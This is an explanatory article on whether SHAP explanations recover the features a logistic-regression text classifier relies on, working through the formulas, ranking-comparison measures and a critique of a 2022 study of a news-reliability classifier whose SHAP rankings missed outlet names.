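# Whether SHAP explanations of text classifiers recover the features a linear model relies on

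## Linear text classifiers, SHAP values and how feature lists are compared

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It assigns each feature, or model input, a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They based it on the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

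People mostly apply SHAP to models they can't read directly, such as neural networks, so they have no independent list of the features the model uses to check the explanations against. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results, so anyone can look up how it uses a feature and check SHAP's explanation against that. Tests of this kind on text have found anything from near-perfect to near-random agreement. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) found that only 18 of SHAP's top 50 features matched the top 50 of their linear news classifier. Judging such figures requires knowing what the classifier computes, what SHAP computes from it, and how much two lists of words would overlap by chance.

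### From a document to log-odds

A text classifier sorts documents into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A linear classifier usually represents each document as a "bag of words", a row of numbers with one number for each entry in a vocabulary collected from the training documents. This representation ignores word order, but the vocabulary can include n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words such as "not good", which preserve a little of the order. Most of these numbers are zero because each document uses only a small part of the vocabulary. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the user guide of a standard Python library, gives the example of 10,000 emails that together use about 100,000 different words, while each email uses only 100 to 1,000 of them. In typical text data, more than 99% of the numbers are zero.

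With raw counts, words like "the" and "is" would swamp everything else. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In scikit-learn's default version the factor is

idf = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df)] + 1

where n is the number of documents and df the number that contain the word. The software then divides each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), which puts long and short documents on the same scale.

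The guide works this out for six documents and three unnamed terms. We can treat the documents as film reviews and the terms as "the", "dull" and "superb". "The" occurs in all six reviews, "dull" in one and "superb" in two, which gives factors of 1, 2.25 and 1.85. The first review has "the" three times, "superb" once and no "dull", so its row is 3, 0, 1.85 before scaling and 0.852, 0, 0.524 after. "Superb" occurs a third as often as "the" in this review, but its scaled value is more than 60% as large.

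Logistic regression takes such a row, multiplies each value by a coefficient and adds an intercept b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training fits the coefficients and the intercept to documents whose class is already known. The sum z is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a short film review and six hand-made features, including the numbers of positive and negative words. In this example z is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts into a 70% probability that the review is positive.

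Suppose training has produced coefficients for the three-word vocabulary of +0.2 for "the", −3 for "dull" and +2 for "superb", with an intercept of 0.1. The log-odds of the first review are 0.2 × 0.852 − 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.524 + 0.1 = 1.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. The model is linear only on the log-odds scale. Moving from log-odds of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98.

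Classifiers of this kind remain in use because they need little computation and are not much less accurate than neural models. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 50,000 film reviews from the website IMDb and measured 88.9% accuracy for logistic regression on TF-IDF values and 93.0% for RoBERTa, a neural language model.

Even this tiny model gives two rankings of its words, each with a different word first. Jurafsky and Martin describe a feature's coefficient as its importance to the decision, and by that standard "dull" comes first. But "dull" does not occur in the first review, so it adds nothing to that review's sum. If one multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value in that review, "superb" comes first with 1.05, "the" is second with 0.17, and "dull" has zero.

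### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule can divide any result that a group produces among the group's members. Each member's share is the average change in the result when that member joins, taken over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose a nonlinear classifier scores the review "not good", and its log-odds are 0 with neither word, +2 with "good" alone, −0.5 with "not" alone and −1.5 with both. If "good" is added first, it changes the log-odds by +2, and "not" then changes them by −3.5, from 2 to −1.5. If "not" is added first, it changes them by −0.5, and "good" then changes them by −1, from −0.5 to −1.5. The Shapley value of "good" is the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of −3.5 and −0.5, which is −2. The two values sum to −1.5, the log-odds with both words.

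For n features, write v(S) for the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two words there are two such sets, the empty one and the one holding the other word, and each has a weight of one half.

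Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that are a sum with one term per feature, only SHAP values satisfy all three of the following properties. The terms must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must have a SHAP value of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's SHAP value must not fall (consistency).

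The proof does not specify what it means for a model to run without a feature. A logistic regression with 10,000 coefficients needs a value for each of its 10,000 features. SHAP handles missing features by averaging. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output when the features in S have their values from this document and the other features vary as they do in a background collection of documents. With no features known, v is the average prediction, which is why SHAP values measure the distance from the average.

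### What the formula becomes for a linear model

In the "not good" example the order of joining mattered, because the effect of "good" depended on whether "not" was already there. In a linear model no feature's effect depends on another's, and the long sum collapses. Assume with Lundberg and Lee that the features are independent, so that knowing some of them does not alter the expected values of the rest. Then

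v(S) = (sum of wⱼxⱼ over the features in S) + (sum of wⱼE[xⱼ] over the features not in S) + b

where E[xⱼ] is the average value of feature j. When feature i joins, the term wᵢE[xᵢ] drops out and wᵢxᵢ comes in. Nothing else moves. The change is wᵢxᵢ − wᵢE[xᵢ] for every set S, and since the weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1, the weighted average of these identical changes is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

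or, in words, coefficient × (value − average value). Lundberg and Lee print the starting point of the sum as the intercept b. For the values to add up to the prediction it has to be the average prediction, which equals b only if the average contributions wⱼE[xⱼ] happen to sum to zero.

Applied to the first of the six reviews, the formula gives the following.

| Word | Coefficient | TF-IDF value | Average TF-IDF value | Coefficient × value | SHAP value |
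|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | +0.2 | 0.852 | 0.839 | +0.170 | +0.002 |
| dull | −3 | 0 | 0.139 | 0 | +0.416 |
| superb | +2 | 0.524 | 0.217 | +1.049 | +0.615 |

The average log-odds over the six reviews are 0.285. Adding the three SHAP values gives 1.319, the model's output for this review.

The word "dull" has the second-largest SHAP value in the first review, although it does not appear there. The average frequency of "dull" across reviews is above zero, so its absence raises this review's log-odds relative to the average. In the fifth review, where "dull" occurs twice, its SHAP value is −2.08. A word can therefore push towards different classes in different documents, even though its coefficient never changes. The word "the" is common in all the reviews and about as frequent in the first as in any other, so its SHAP value there is almost zero.

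The SHAP library includes an example of this on real data, *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, which fits a logistic regression to the TF-IDF values of IMDb reviews and reaches 85% accuracy on 5,000 held-out reviews. Its plots show entries such as "bad=0", where a word with a TF-IDF value of zero has a nonzero SHAP value, and the accompanying text includes the remark that absent words are often just as important as present ones. (One sentence there has the sign backwards. The model predicts the probability of a positive review, so a higher SHAP value makes a positive verdict more likely.) These nonzero SHAP values are consistent with the missingness property, because "missing" there means that the explanation treats the value as unknown, and a TF-IDF value of zero is known.

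If the background is a single empty document, every average is zero, so the formula reduces to coefficient × value and absent words get a SHAP value of zero. Shanto and colleagues describe the SHAP values of their linear support vector machine, another type of linear classifier, as this product of TF-IDF value and coefficient. Their description is correct for an empty background but not for an average one, and in the table above the second-ranked feature differs between the two. Anyone comparing a SHAP ranking with a model's own ranking needs to know which background the analyst chose.

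Whether to treat features as independent is another choice. Words are not independent, since "Hong", for example, rarely appears without "Kong". Suppose a model has a large coefficient for "Hong" and a coefficient of zero for "Kong". If SHAP fills in the withheld features without regard to the known ones, "Kong" has a SHAP value of zero. If it takes the correlation into account, the contribution is split between the two words. The SHAP library's documentation calls the first version "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". The first is the natural choice for finding which features a linear model relies on, and the short formula holds for it however strongly the words correlate. It is also the only version that the library's tool for linear models offers for sparse data, the compressed format in which software usually stores text.

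### LinearSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME

LinearSHAP computes exact SHAP values directly from that formula, using the coefficients and the average of each feature.

KernelSHAP makes no use of the coefficients and works on any model that one can query. It picks a subset of the features, builds an input in which those features keep their values from the document while the rest take background values, and records the model's output. After many such queries it fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which features were in the subset. The coefficients of this regression are the estimated SHAP values. Everything depends on how much weight each subset carries in the regression, and Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the answer come out as Shapley values. For a subset of s features out of n, the weight is

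(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two has 0.125. Very small and very large subsets count most, since they come closest to showing the effect of a single feature alone. The empty and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the values to add up correctly.

Computing exact SHAP values for an arbitrary model would require all 2ⁿ subsets of its n features, more than a billion for 30 features, so KernelSHAP samples subsets instead. By default, the SHAP library queries the model 2n + 2,048 times per document, or 22,048 times for a vocabulary of 10,000.

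On a linear model, KernelSHAP should give the same values as the formula coefficient × (value − average value). The log-odds are a sum with one term per feature, so KernelSHAP's regression can fit them without error and recovers those values once it has enough different subsets of features. However, since version 0.47.0 the library's default keeps only ten features per prediction, so a "top 50" for one document would consist of ten words and forty zeros. The formula also no longer applies if a user passes KernelSHAP the classifier's probabilities, because the explanation then includes the sigmoid. The library can convert the results to log-odds, but it first averages the probabilities over the background, so the match is exact only when the background is a single document.

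LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is older than SHAP, and many of the tests include it for comparison. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the method. For text, LIME makes several thousand copies of the document with random words deleted and records the classifier's probability for each one. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then chooses a small number K of words and fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the presence or absence of those words. The linear model's K coefficients are the explanation.

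In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Finding accidental cues like these is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

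KernelSHAP is nearly a version of LIME. Both fit a weighted linear regression to the model's output on altered inputs, and Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP by finding the weights that would make LIME's coefficients Shapley values. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgment, and its coefficients need not add up to the prediction. Unlike KernelSHAP, LIME only deletes words that are in the document, so "dull" could never appear in its explanation of the first review.

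### One document or the whole model

SHAP values and LIME weights apply to a single document, while a linear model's coefficients are the same for every document. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that globally important features may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa. A mismatch between a SHAP explanation of one review and a list of the largest coefficients therefore does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

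To rank features for the whole model, analysts usually compute SHAP values for many documents and average the absolute values for each feature. The result is the averaged SHAP importance. Absolute values are necessary because a linear model's signed SHAP values measure deviations from the average, so each feature's values average to exactly zero over the background documents. For example, "dull" has +0.416 in five of the six reviews and −2.08 in the sixth, which add up to zero. With absolute values, the averages are 0.69 for "dull", 0.58 for "superb" and 0.03 for "the". Averaged SHAP importance depends on how often a word occurs as well as on its coefficient.

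Bašić and colleagues built their SHAP ranking this way, which is common in applied work. *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025) uses the same average for a classifier of true and fake news. It concludes from the SHAP values that the classifier had learned an accidental textual pattern in the dataset rather than the difference between true and false stories. Such a conclusion depends on the SHAP values identifying the features the classifier uses.

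Testing whether SHAP recovers the features a linear classifier relies on requires a reference ranking of features taken from the model itself. Researchers can rank features by the size of their coefficients, by coefficient × feature value in one document, or by the average of that product over many documents, and these rankings may disagree. The same SHAP values may therefore score low against one ranking and high against another.

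### Scoring one list against another

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists about how they compare explanations. Twenty-one said the set of top features was the most critical information, and they typically looked at the first five to ten. Twenty-four thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable. Most scores of agreement between two rankings therefore use only the ranks.

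Here are two invented lists of scores for the same six words, with ranks by absolute size.

| Word | Score in list A | Rank in A | Score in list B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | +3.0 | 1 | +0.5 | 3 |
| tedious | −2.6 | 2 | −0.3 | 5 |
| clumsy | −2.0 | 3 | −0.7 | 2 |
| funny | +1.5 | 4 | +0.9 | 1 |
| plot | −0.4 | 5 | −0.1 | 6 |
| film | +0.1 | 6 | +0.4 | 4 |

Top-k overlap, which *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* calls feature agreement, is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. For example, the top-3 lists "gripping, tedious, clumsy" and "funny, clumsy, gripping" share two words, so their overlap is 2/3.

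Jaccard similarity is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, which here is 2/4, or 0.5. When both lists have length k, an overlap of o corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of o/(2 − o). The two measures then carry the same information, but Jaccard similarity is lower when the lists match only partly. The 18 matches out of 50 in the news study give an overlap of 0.36 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.22. A reader who saw these two figures in different papers could easily mistake them for different results.

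Spearman's rank correlation uses the positions of all the features. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, with 0 as the expected score of a random order. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The differences in the table are 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 2, their squares sum to 28, and ρ = 1 − 168/210 = 0.2. So the same pair of lists agrees on two thirds of its top three and has a correlation not far above zero. Under a stricter measure in the same paper, rank agreement, a shared feature counts only if it has the same position in both lists, and the top-three score is zero.

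The choice of k alone can determine whether a comparison succeeds or fails. As k goes from 1 to 6, the overlap of these two lists is 0, 0, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 1. The last value must be 1 because there are only six features, so both lists contain all of them.

The comparison also depends on whether the ranking uses signs. The ranks above come from absolute values, as is usual. Ranking the words from most positive to most negative instead puts "gripping", "funny" and "film" in the top three of both lists, in some order, and raises the overlap from 2/3 to 1 and Spearman's ρ from 0.2 to 0.89. Agreement on which words are positive and which negative raises these scores but has no effect when words are ranked by absolute value. Averaged SHAP importance has no sign, so a fair comparison must also use the coefficients' absolute values.

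Some overlap arises by chance. If the second list were k features drawn at random from n, each feature in the first list would have a k/n chance of being in it, so the expected overlap would be k/n and the expected number of shared features k²/n. In the six-word example with k = 3, the expected overlap is one half, and a random list shares at least two of the three words half the time, so an overlap of 2/3 is little evidence that the lists agree beyond chance.

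Chance overlap is a serious problem when there are few features, and many tests of SHAP use tables of data with few features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* uses a criminal-justice dataset with seven features and a credit dataset with twenty, on which a random top five has an expected overlap of 0.71 and 0.25 respectively. In text the expected overlap is close to zero. The news classifier had 30,000 features, so two random top-50 lists have an expected overlap of 0.0017, or less than a tenth of one word. The 18 matches are more than 200 times that level, which rules out the two lists being unrelated. This doesn't make 18 a good score, because random guessing is a very weak baseline, and two rankings that both happen to favour common words would also overlap far more than chance. The value of n also depends on the test. If a researcher ranks only the words inside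 one document, n is the number of different words in that document, and with 100 different words the expected overlap of two random top-ten lists is 0.1.

Vocabulary size affects rank correlation differently. If 94 unimportant words are added to the table and both lists rank them below the original six in the same order, ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.9998. If the lists rank those 94 words in unrelated orders instead, still below the six, ρ averages about 0.17. Neither addition changes how the lists rank the original six words, which are the only ones anyone would look at. The 2022 paper computes the correlation over a set of features the user selects, whereas *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which adopts the same measures, computes it over all features.

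The second practice is risky for text because most words in the vocabulary are absent from any one document and can all score zero. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words, a document contains 500 of them, and two lists rank the words by scores that are zero for absent words, such as coefficient × value. Both lists then have the same 99,500 words tied at the bottom. Spearman's correlation, with tied words sharing their average rank, exceeds 0.999 even if the lists rank the document's 500 words in exactly opposite orders.

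## The news-reliability study in which SHAP missed outlet names

Bašić and two colleagues at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences presented their study at a Benelux conference on artificial intelligence in November 2022. They suspected that misinformation detectors learn to recognise particular news websites instead of unreliable news, and they wanted to see whether SHAP would expose this. They needed a classifier with a known flaw, so they chose the NELA-GT-2019 collection of articles, because earlier work on its 2018 edition had found that models learn to identify the outlets. In a logistic regression, this flaw should be visible in the coefficients of outlet names.

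### One label per outlet

NELA-GT-2019 contains 1.12 million English-language articles from 260 news sources. Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2020) collected them by scraping the sources' news feeds twice a day throughout 2019. Each source is labeled reliable, mixed or unreliable, and every article takes its source's label, since nobody judged the articles individually.

Bašić and colleagues describe these labels as an aggregate of scores from seven fact-checking websites. Gruppi and colleagues collected assessments from seven organisations but computed the three-way label from only one, Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. A source counts as unreliable if the website flags it as conspiracy or pseudoscience or rates its factual reporting low or very low, and as reliable if the rating is high or very high. Although label quality matters a great deal for detecting misinformation,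 it matters very little for testing SHAP, because the test concerns what the model learned from the labels, whether or not they are correct.

Labelling articles by source takes little work, but it mislabels some of them. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and very similar to what the BBC published that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the newspaper has a low rating.

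Giving all of an outlet's articles the same label also creates a shortcut, because a model can classify them correctly by recognising the outlet, regardless of the claims in them.

### The drop in accuracy on unseen outlets

Bašić and colleagues drew two subsets from the collection, each with 10,000 training, 3,000 validation and 3,000 test articles, though their results tables show 6,000 test articles, 3,000 per class. They left out the "mixed" sources, balanced the two remaining classes, dropped texts shorter than 150 characters and cut long ones to 500 tokens. Articles from the same outlet can appear in both the training and test data in the random subset, but not in the disjoint subset.

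They trained a logistic regression on each subset, using the TF-IDF values of the 30,000 most frequent single words, word pairs and word triples from the title and text. They merged the training and validation articles and chose the model's settings by ten-fold cross-validation. They kept outlet names and very common words, which many analysts remove, to see how SHAP would rank them.

The two splits follow the design of Zhou and colleagues, who used the 2018 edition. Both teams also trained neural language models for comparison.

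| Study | Model | Input | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, disjoint split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bašić and colleagues | Logistic regression | Title and text | 83.75% | 74.48% |
| Bašić and colleagues | DistilBERT | Title and text | 91.3% | 75.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Logistic regression | Title only | 77.45% | 67.18% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa | Title and text | 96.94% | 80.36% |

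In the random split, anything that identifies an outlet also identifies the label. This doesn't help in the disjoint split, where the test articles come from outlets that are not in the training data. Bašić and colleagues' logistic regression made 975 errors on the random split and about 1,530 on the disjoint one, which suggests that part of its success on the random split came from recognising outlets.

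The drop alone doesn't prove this, because unseen outlets may also cover different subjects, and some sets of outlets are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues repeated the disjoint split five times, and the accuracy of their logistic regression had a standard deviation of 4.13 percentage points. Bašić and colleagues report only one split of each kind, so their drop of 9.27 points could easily have been several points larger or smaller with other outlets in the test set.

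In a more direct test, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the websites. All of a website's articles still shared one label, but that label was now arbitrary, so a model could beat 50% only by learning which website had which label. Their logistic regression reached 66.29% from titles alone, and RoBERTa reached 95.04% from titles and texts, almost as high as with the true labels. So a linear model can learn a good deal about who published an article from its headline alone.

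An outlet's name is only one clue to its identity. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, removed about 4,100 news-site names from the 2018 articles before training. One of their classifiers, a small neural network, used the TF-IDF values of words and word pairs. Its AUC (the probability that it scores a random unreliable article above a random reliable one) was still 0.97 on a random split but fell to 0.72 on unseen outlets. Bozarth and Budak suggest that house style, such as the *New York Times*' custom of calling the president "Mr.", reveals an outlet's identity.

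Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the same in another widely used news dataset, where all the genuine articles come from Reuters. The name "Reuters" occurs in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, but removing it lowered a logistic regression's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) only from 0.994 to 0.989. After further cleaning had brought the score to 0.981, Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest coefficients, and the retrained model still scored 0.926.

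These results matter for interpreting the SHAP test. Bašić and colleagues give good evidence that their model learned about sources, and the large coefficients on outlet names show that these were among the clues it used. They don't report the accuracy of a model trained without the names, so we don't know how much the predictions depended on them.

### How the two rankings were built

Bašić and colleagues compared the rankings for the logistic regression trained on the random subset. They say similar effects appear on the disjoint subset but give no figures for it.

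The reference ranking orders the 30,000 features by their coefficients. Bašić and colleagues call it a "gold standard" of feature importance. They plot the coefficients' absolute values, so words that point to reliable news appear in the same list as words that point to unreliable news.

The SHAP ranking uses SHAP importance averaged over the entire dataset, which the researchers could compute because the model is simple and the subsets are small. The comparison is therefore between a fixed property of the model and an average over a particular collection of articles.

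### The overlap between the top features

The overlap between the two lists exceeds 50% only for some lengths between 13 and 33. It peaks at 58.82% for the top 17, where the lists share ten features. Beyond the top 46, it settles between 35% and 40%. In the top 50, 18 features match, or 36%.

Chance explains almost none of the 18-feature overlap, since two random top-50 lists would share less than a tenth of one feature on average. The rankings could overlap more if both favored common words, but that preference would have to be extreme to explain 18 shared features. Two random lists of 50 would share that many on average only if both came from the same pool of about 139 features.

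The rankings are clearly related, but they disagree on 32 of 50 features, mostly those lower in the coefficient list. In the published ranks, SHAP's top 50 includes 15 of the 22 features with the largest coefficients, including the first six ("apos", "read more", "tass", "read", "mr" and "but"). It includes only three of the 28 features from 23rd to 50th place, a difference that the overall overlap of 36% doesn't show.

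The count also treats overlapping phrases as separate features. The coefficient list includes "article", "this article", "article was" and "this article was", all missing from SHAP's top 50, so what may be one stock phrase accounts for four misses. The matches overlap too, though less, with pairs such as "read" and "read more", "said" and "said the", and "according" and "according to". Eighteen matches out of 50 is therefore a rough measure of how many separate clues the two lists share.

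### The missing outlet names

Ten of the 50 largest coefficients belong to the names of news organisations or to phrases containing them. SHAP's top 50 includes one of the ten.

| Feature | Rank by coefficient | In SHAP's top 50? |
|---|---|---|
| tass | 3 | yes, 30th |
| ap | 7 | no |
| natural news | 9 | no |
| cnsnews | 23 | no |
| cnsnews com | 24 | no |
| breitbart | 30 | no |
| msnbc | 41 | no |
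| cnn | 43 | no |
| tass the | 44 | no |
| rt | 46 | no |

The exception, the Russian news agency TASS, falls from third place to 30th. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP fails to capture the source bias, and that it might have the same shortcoming with biases in text datasets in general.

The omission is serious for anyone who uses SHAP to audit a classifier. Almost any reader who saw "natural news" and "breitbart" would realize that the model was using publishers' names, but neither is in the SHAP list. Names are only part of the source bias, though, and SHAP's top 50 includes other likely traces of it, so the evidence doesn't show that SHAP missed the bias entirely. The list includes "mr", which Bozarth and Budak give as an example of house style, and "read more", a typical link text on news sites. It also includes "apos", the feature with the largest coefficient, which is probably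 a remnant of the code for an apostrophe on web pages and would depend on how a given site formats its text. These clues are harder to interpret than an outlet's name, and someone who didn't already suspect the problem might well overlook them.

An outlet's name in an article also doesn't always identify the publisher. Many newspapers print reports from the Associated Press (AP), and many outlets write about CNN, so the coefficient of "cnn" may partly reflect how other outlets write about it. Bašić and colleagues don't say how often each name occurs in its own outlet's articles and how often in others.

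### The function words in SHAP's list

Bašić and colleagues also object to the features SHAP ranked highly instead. They classify 20 of the 32 features that only SHAP placed in the top 50 as function words or combinations of them. Most of these rank much lower by coefficient.

| Rank by coefficient | Function words only in SHAP's top 50 |
|---|---|
| 51–100 | more than (52), even (66), had (67), at (86) |
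| 101–300 | on (114), it (116), any (131), has (139), in (179), than (202), that the (247), or (268) |
| 301–1,000 | not (344), an (353), its (358), and (462), was (557), is (906) |
| over 1,000 | that (1,125), the (6,557) |

(The count could be 21, since "during", the first feature on the list of those found only by SHAP, is a preposition.) The other features found only by SHAP are mostly common words in political news, such as "trump", "america", "war", "israel" and "president".

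Bašić and colleagues argue that even features ranked 200th or 300th out of 30,000 matter far less to the model than the top 50. They base this on a plot of the coefficients, in which a few values are large and thousands are small. The argument is convincing for "the", which ranked 6,557th, but weak for "more than", which missed the coefficient list's top 50 by two places and still counts as a full disagreement.

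Function words can also be relevant, because outlets use them differently and a classifier can learn the difference. In this model, "but" has the sixth-largest coefficient, and "this" is in the top 22. When Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the headlines of FakeNewsNet, a dataset with many stories about celebrities, "at" and "the" were among the five words that pointed most strongly to reliable news. The function words in SHAP's explanations are therefore suspect only because their coefficients rank low, and only if a coefficient is the right measure of a feature's importance.

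### What Bašić and colleagues concluded

Bašić and colleagues write that SHAP "performs rather poorly" at detecting the features relevant to the model, with "great inconsistencies" between its explanations and the model's most important features. They say SHAP does not identify the source biases in the data and the model, and highlights many irrelevant features. They consider this finding their most important contribution because people often take explanations of opaque models for granted and have no direct way to check them. They conclude that SHAP "might not be a suitable method for textual data" and propose developing explanation methods designed for text or extending existing ones.

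They support this with unsystematic observations of individual articles. In several cases, SHAP listed the same word as the top contributor to the reliable class in one article and to the unreliable class in another. They call this impossible and take it as a sign that SHAP is unreliable, but the formula coefficient × (value − average value) allows it.

DistilBERT was 7.6 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on the random split but only 0.9 points more accurate on the disjoint split. Bašić and colleagues therefore recommend more work on simple, readable models, which need less computation and may do nearly as well once outlet identity no longer helps.

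### What the paper leaves out

The paper does not name the version of SHAP that produced the values for the logistic regression. It describes SHAP as a method that changes the input features and observes the effect on the output, and it mentions that special versions exist for linear models. The current SHAP library chooses an algorithm automatically unless the user specifies one. The study most likely used LinearSHAP, because with 30,000 features, KernelSHAP's default setting would require 62,048 queries per article, or about a billion for 16,000 articles, and then a regression with 30,000 unknowns for each article. If the study used LinearSHAP, sampling error cannot have caused the mismatch, because LinearSHAP computes the values exactly.

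The paper also does not report whether the SHAP values explain probabilities or log-odds. If they explain probabilities, the sigmoid shrinks every feature's effect in articles the model classifies with confidence, so the average over all articles gives more weight to the uncertain cases.

The background data are missing too. The library's SHAP example for logistic regression on text uses the training documents, but an empty document is also possible. The authors observed that one word can be the top contributor to different classes. If they used LinearSHAP, this suggests an average background, because with an empty one a word's SHAP value would always have the same sign as its coefficient.

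Bašić and colleagues give the coefficient ranks of the function words that SHAP ranked highly, but not the SHAP ranks of the outlet names it missed, so "Breitbart" could be 51st in the SHAP ranking or 5,000th. They also don't report how many articles contain each feature, or list the coefficients alongside the averaged SHAP values. With those numbers, a reader could check directly whether SHAP misrepresented the model or whether the two rankings measure different things.

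## Why rare words with large coefficients rank low in averaged SHAP values

A coefficient gives the effect of a change in a word's value, while averaged SHAP importance also depends on how much that value varies across documents. In a linear model, this dependence follows directly from the formula for a single SHAP value, and it is strong enough to rank a rare outlet name below the word "the".

### The formula for averaged importance

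In one document, the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), a result that *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves for linear models with independent features. The coefficient is the same in every document, so it comes out of the average of the absolute values:

averaged SHAP importance = |wᵢ| × mean of |xᵢ − E[xᵢ]|

The second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, its typical distance from its own average. (This assumes that the documents being explained also serve as the background.)

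Take a yes/no feature that is 1 in a share p of the documents and 0 in the rest. Its average is p. The documents that have the feature lie 1 − p above the average, and they make up a share p. The others lie p below it, and they make up a share 1 − p. The mean absolute deviation is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A word's averaged importance is 0.50 times the size of its coefficient if the word appears in half the documents, 0.18 times if it appears in 10% of them, 0.02 times at 1% and 0.002 times at 0.1%. Half of that importance comes from documents that don't contain the word.

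With TF-IDF, a word that is present has a value other than 1, so the result is multiplied by the word's average value in the documents that contain it. The product is exact as long as none of those values falls below the word's average over all documents, which is nearly always true of rare words. "Dull" occurs in one of the six film reviews used earlier, with a TF-IDF value of 0.83. Its deviation is 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 × 0.83 = 0.23, and multiplying this by the coefficient's absolute value, 3, gives the averaged importance of 0.69 found earlier.

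If each feature recorded only whether a word was present, a word in 99% of documents would score as low as a word in 1%. "The" avoids this low score because TF-IDF also measures how heavily a document uses a word, which varies even when every document contains it.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived the equivalent result for logistic regression on normally distributed features, where the averaged importance is the coefficient times the standard deviation times a constant of about 0.80. For a word that is present in 1% of documents and coded as a yes/no feature, the constant is only 0.20. Such a word gets a quarter of the averaged importance of a normally distributed feature with the same coefficient and standard deviation.

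### An outlet name compared with "the"

Suppose an outlet's name has a coefficient of 10, occurs in 1% of articles and has a TF-IDF value of 0.10 in each of them. Suppose also that "the" has a coefficient of 0.5 and a mean absolute deviation of 0.06.

| Feature | Coefficient | Mean absolute deviation | Averaged SHAP importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| outlet name | 10 | 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.00198 | 0.020 |
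| the | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The name's coefficient is 20 times as large as the coefficient for "the", but the feature value for "the" varies 30 times as much across articles, so "the" ranks higher. The two would tie if the name occurred in about 1.5% of articles.

In an article that contains the name, subtracting its average of 0.001 changes little, and its SHAP value is 10 × (0.10 − 0.001) = 0.99. This is enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 and is 33 times the typical SHAP value of "the", so the name would appear at or near the top of that article's explanation. In the other 99% of articles, the name's SHAP value is −0.01.

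An outlet's name could realistically appear in as few as 1% of articles. The full NELA-GT-2019 collection has 260 sources, so the average source supplies about 0.4% of the articles, though other outlets may mention its name too.

This account of the news study is a derivation with invented numbers. Bašić and colleagues neither propose it nor test it.

### How one word can push towards both classes

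The same formula contradicts their remark that a word cannot be the top contributor to the reliable class in one article and to the unreliable class in another. As Kumar and Chandran note, a feature's SHAP value has the same sign as its coefficient only when the feature's value is above its mean.

Suppose that "said" has a coefficient of 3 towards reliable news and an average TF-IDF value of 0.05. In an article where its value is 0.15, it contributes 3 × (0.15 − 0.05) = +0.30 towards "reliable". In an article without it, it contributes −0.15, which counts towards "unreliable". Its contribution can be negative even when the word is present. In a long article that uses "said" once, with a value of 0.02, it contributes −0.09.

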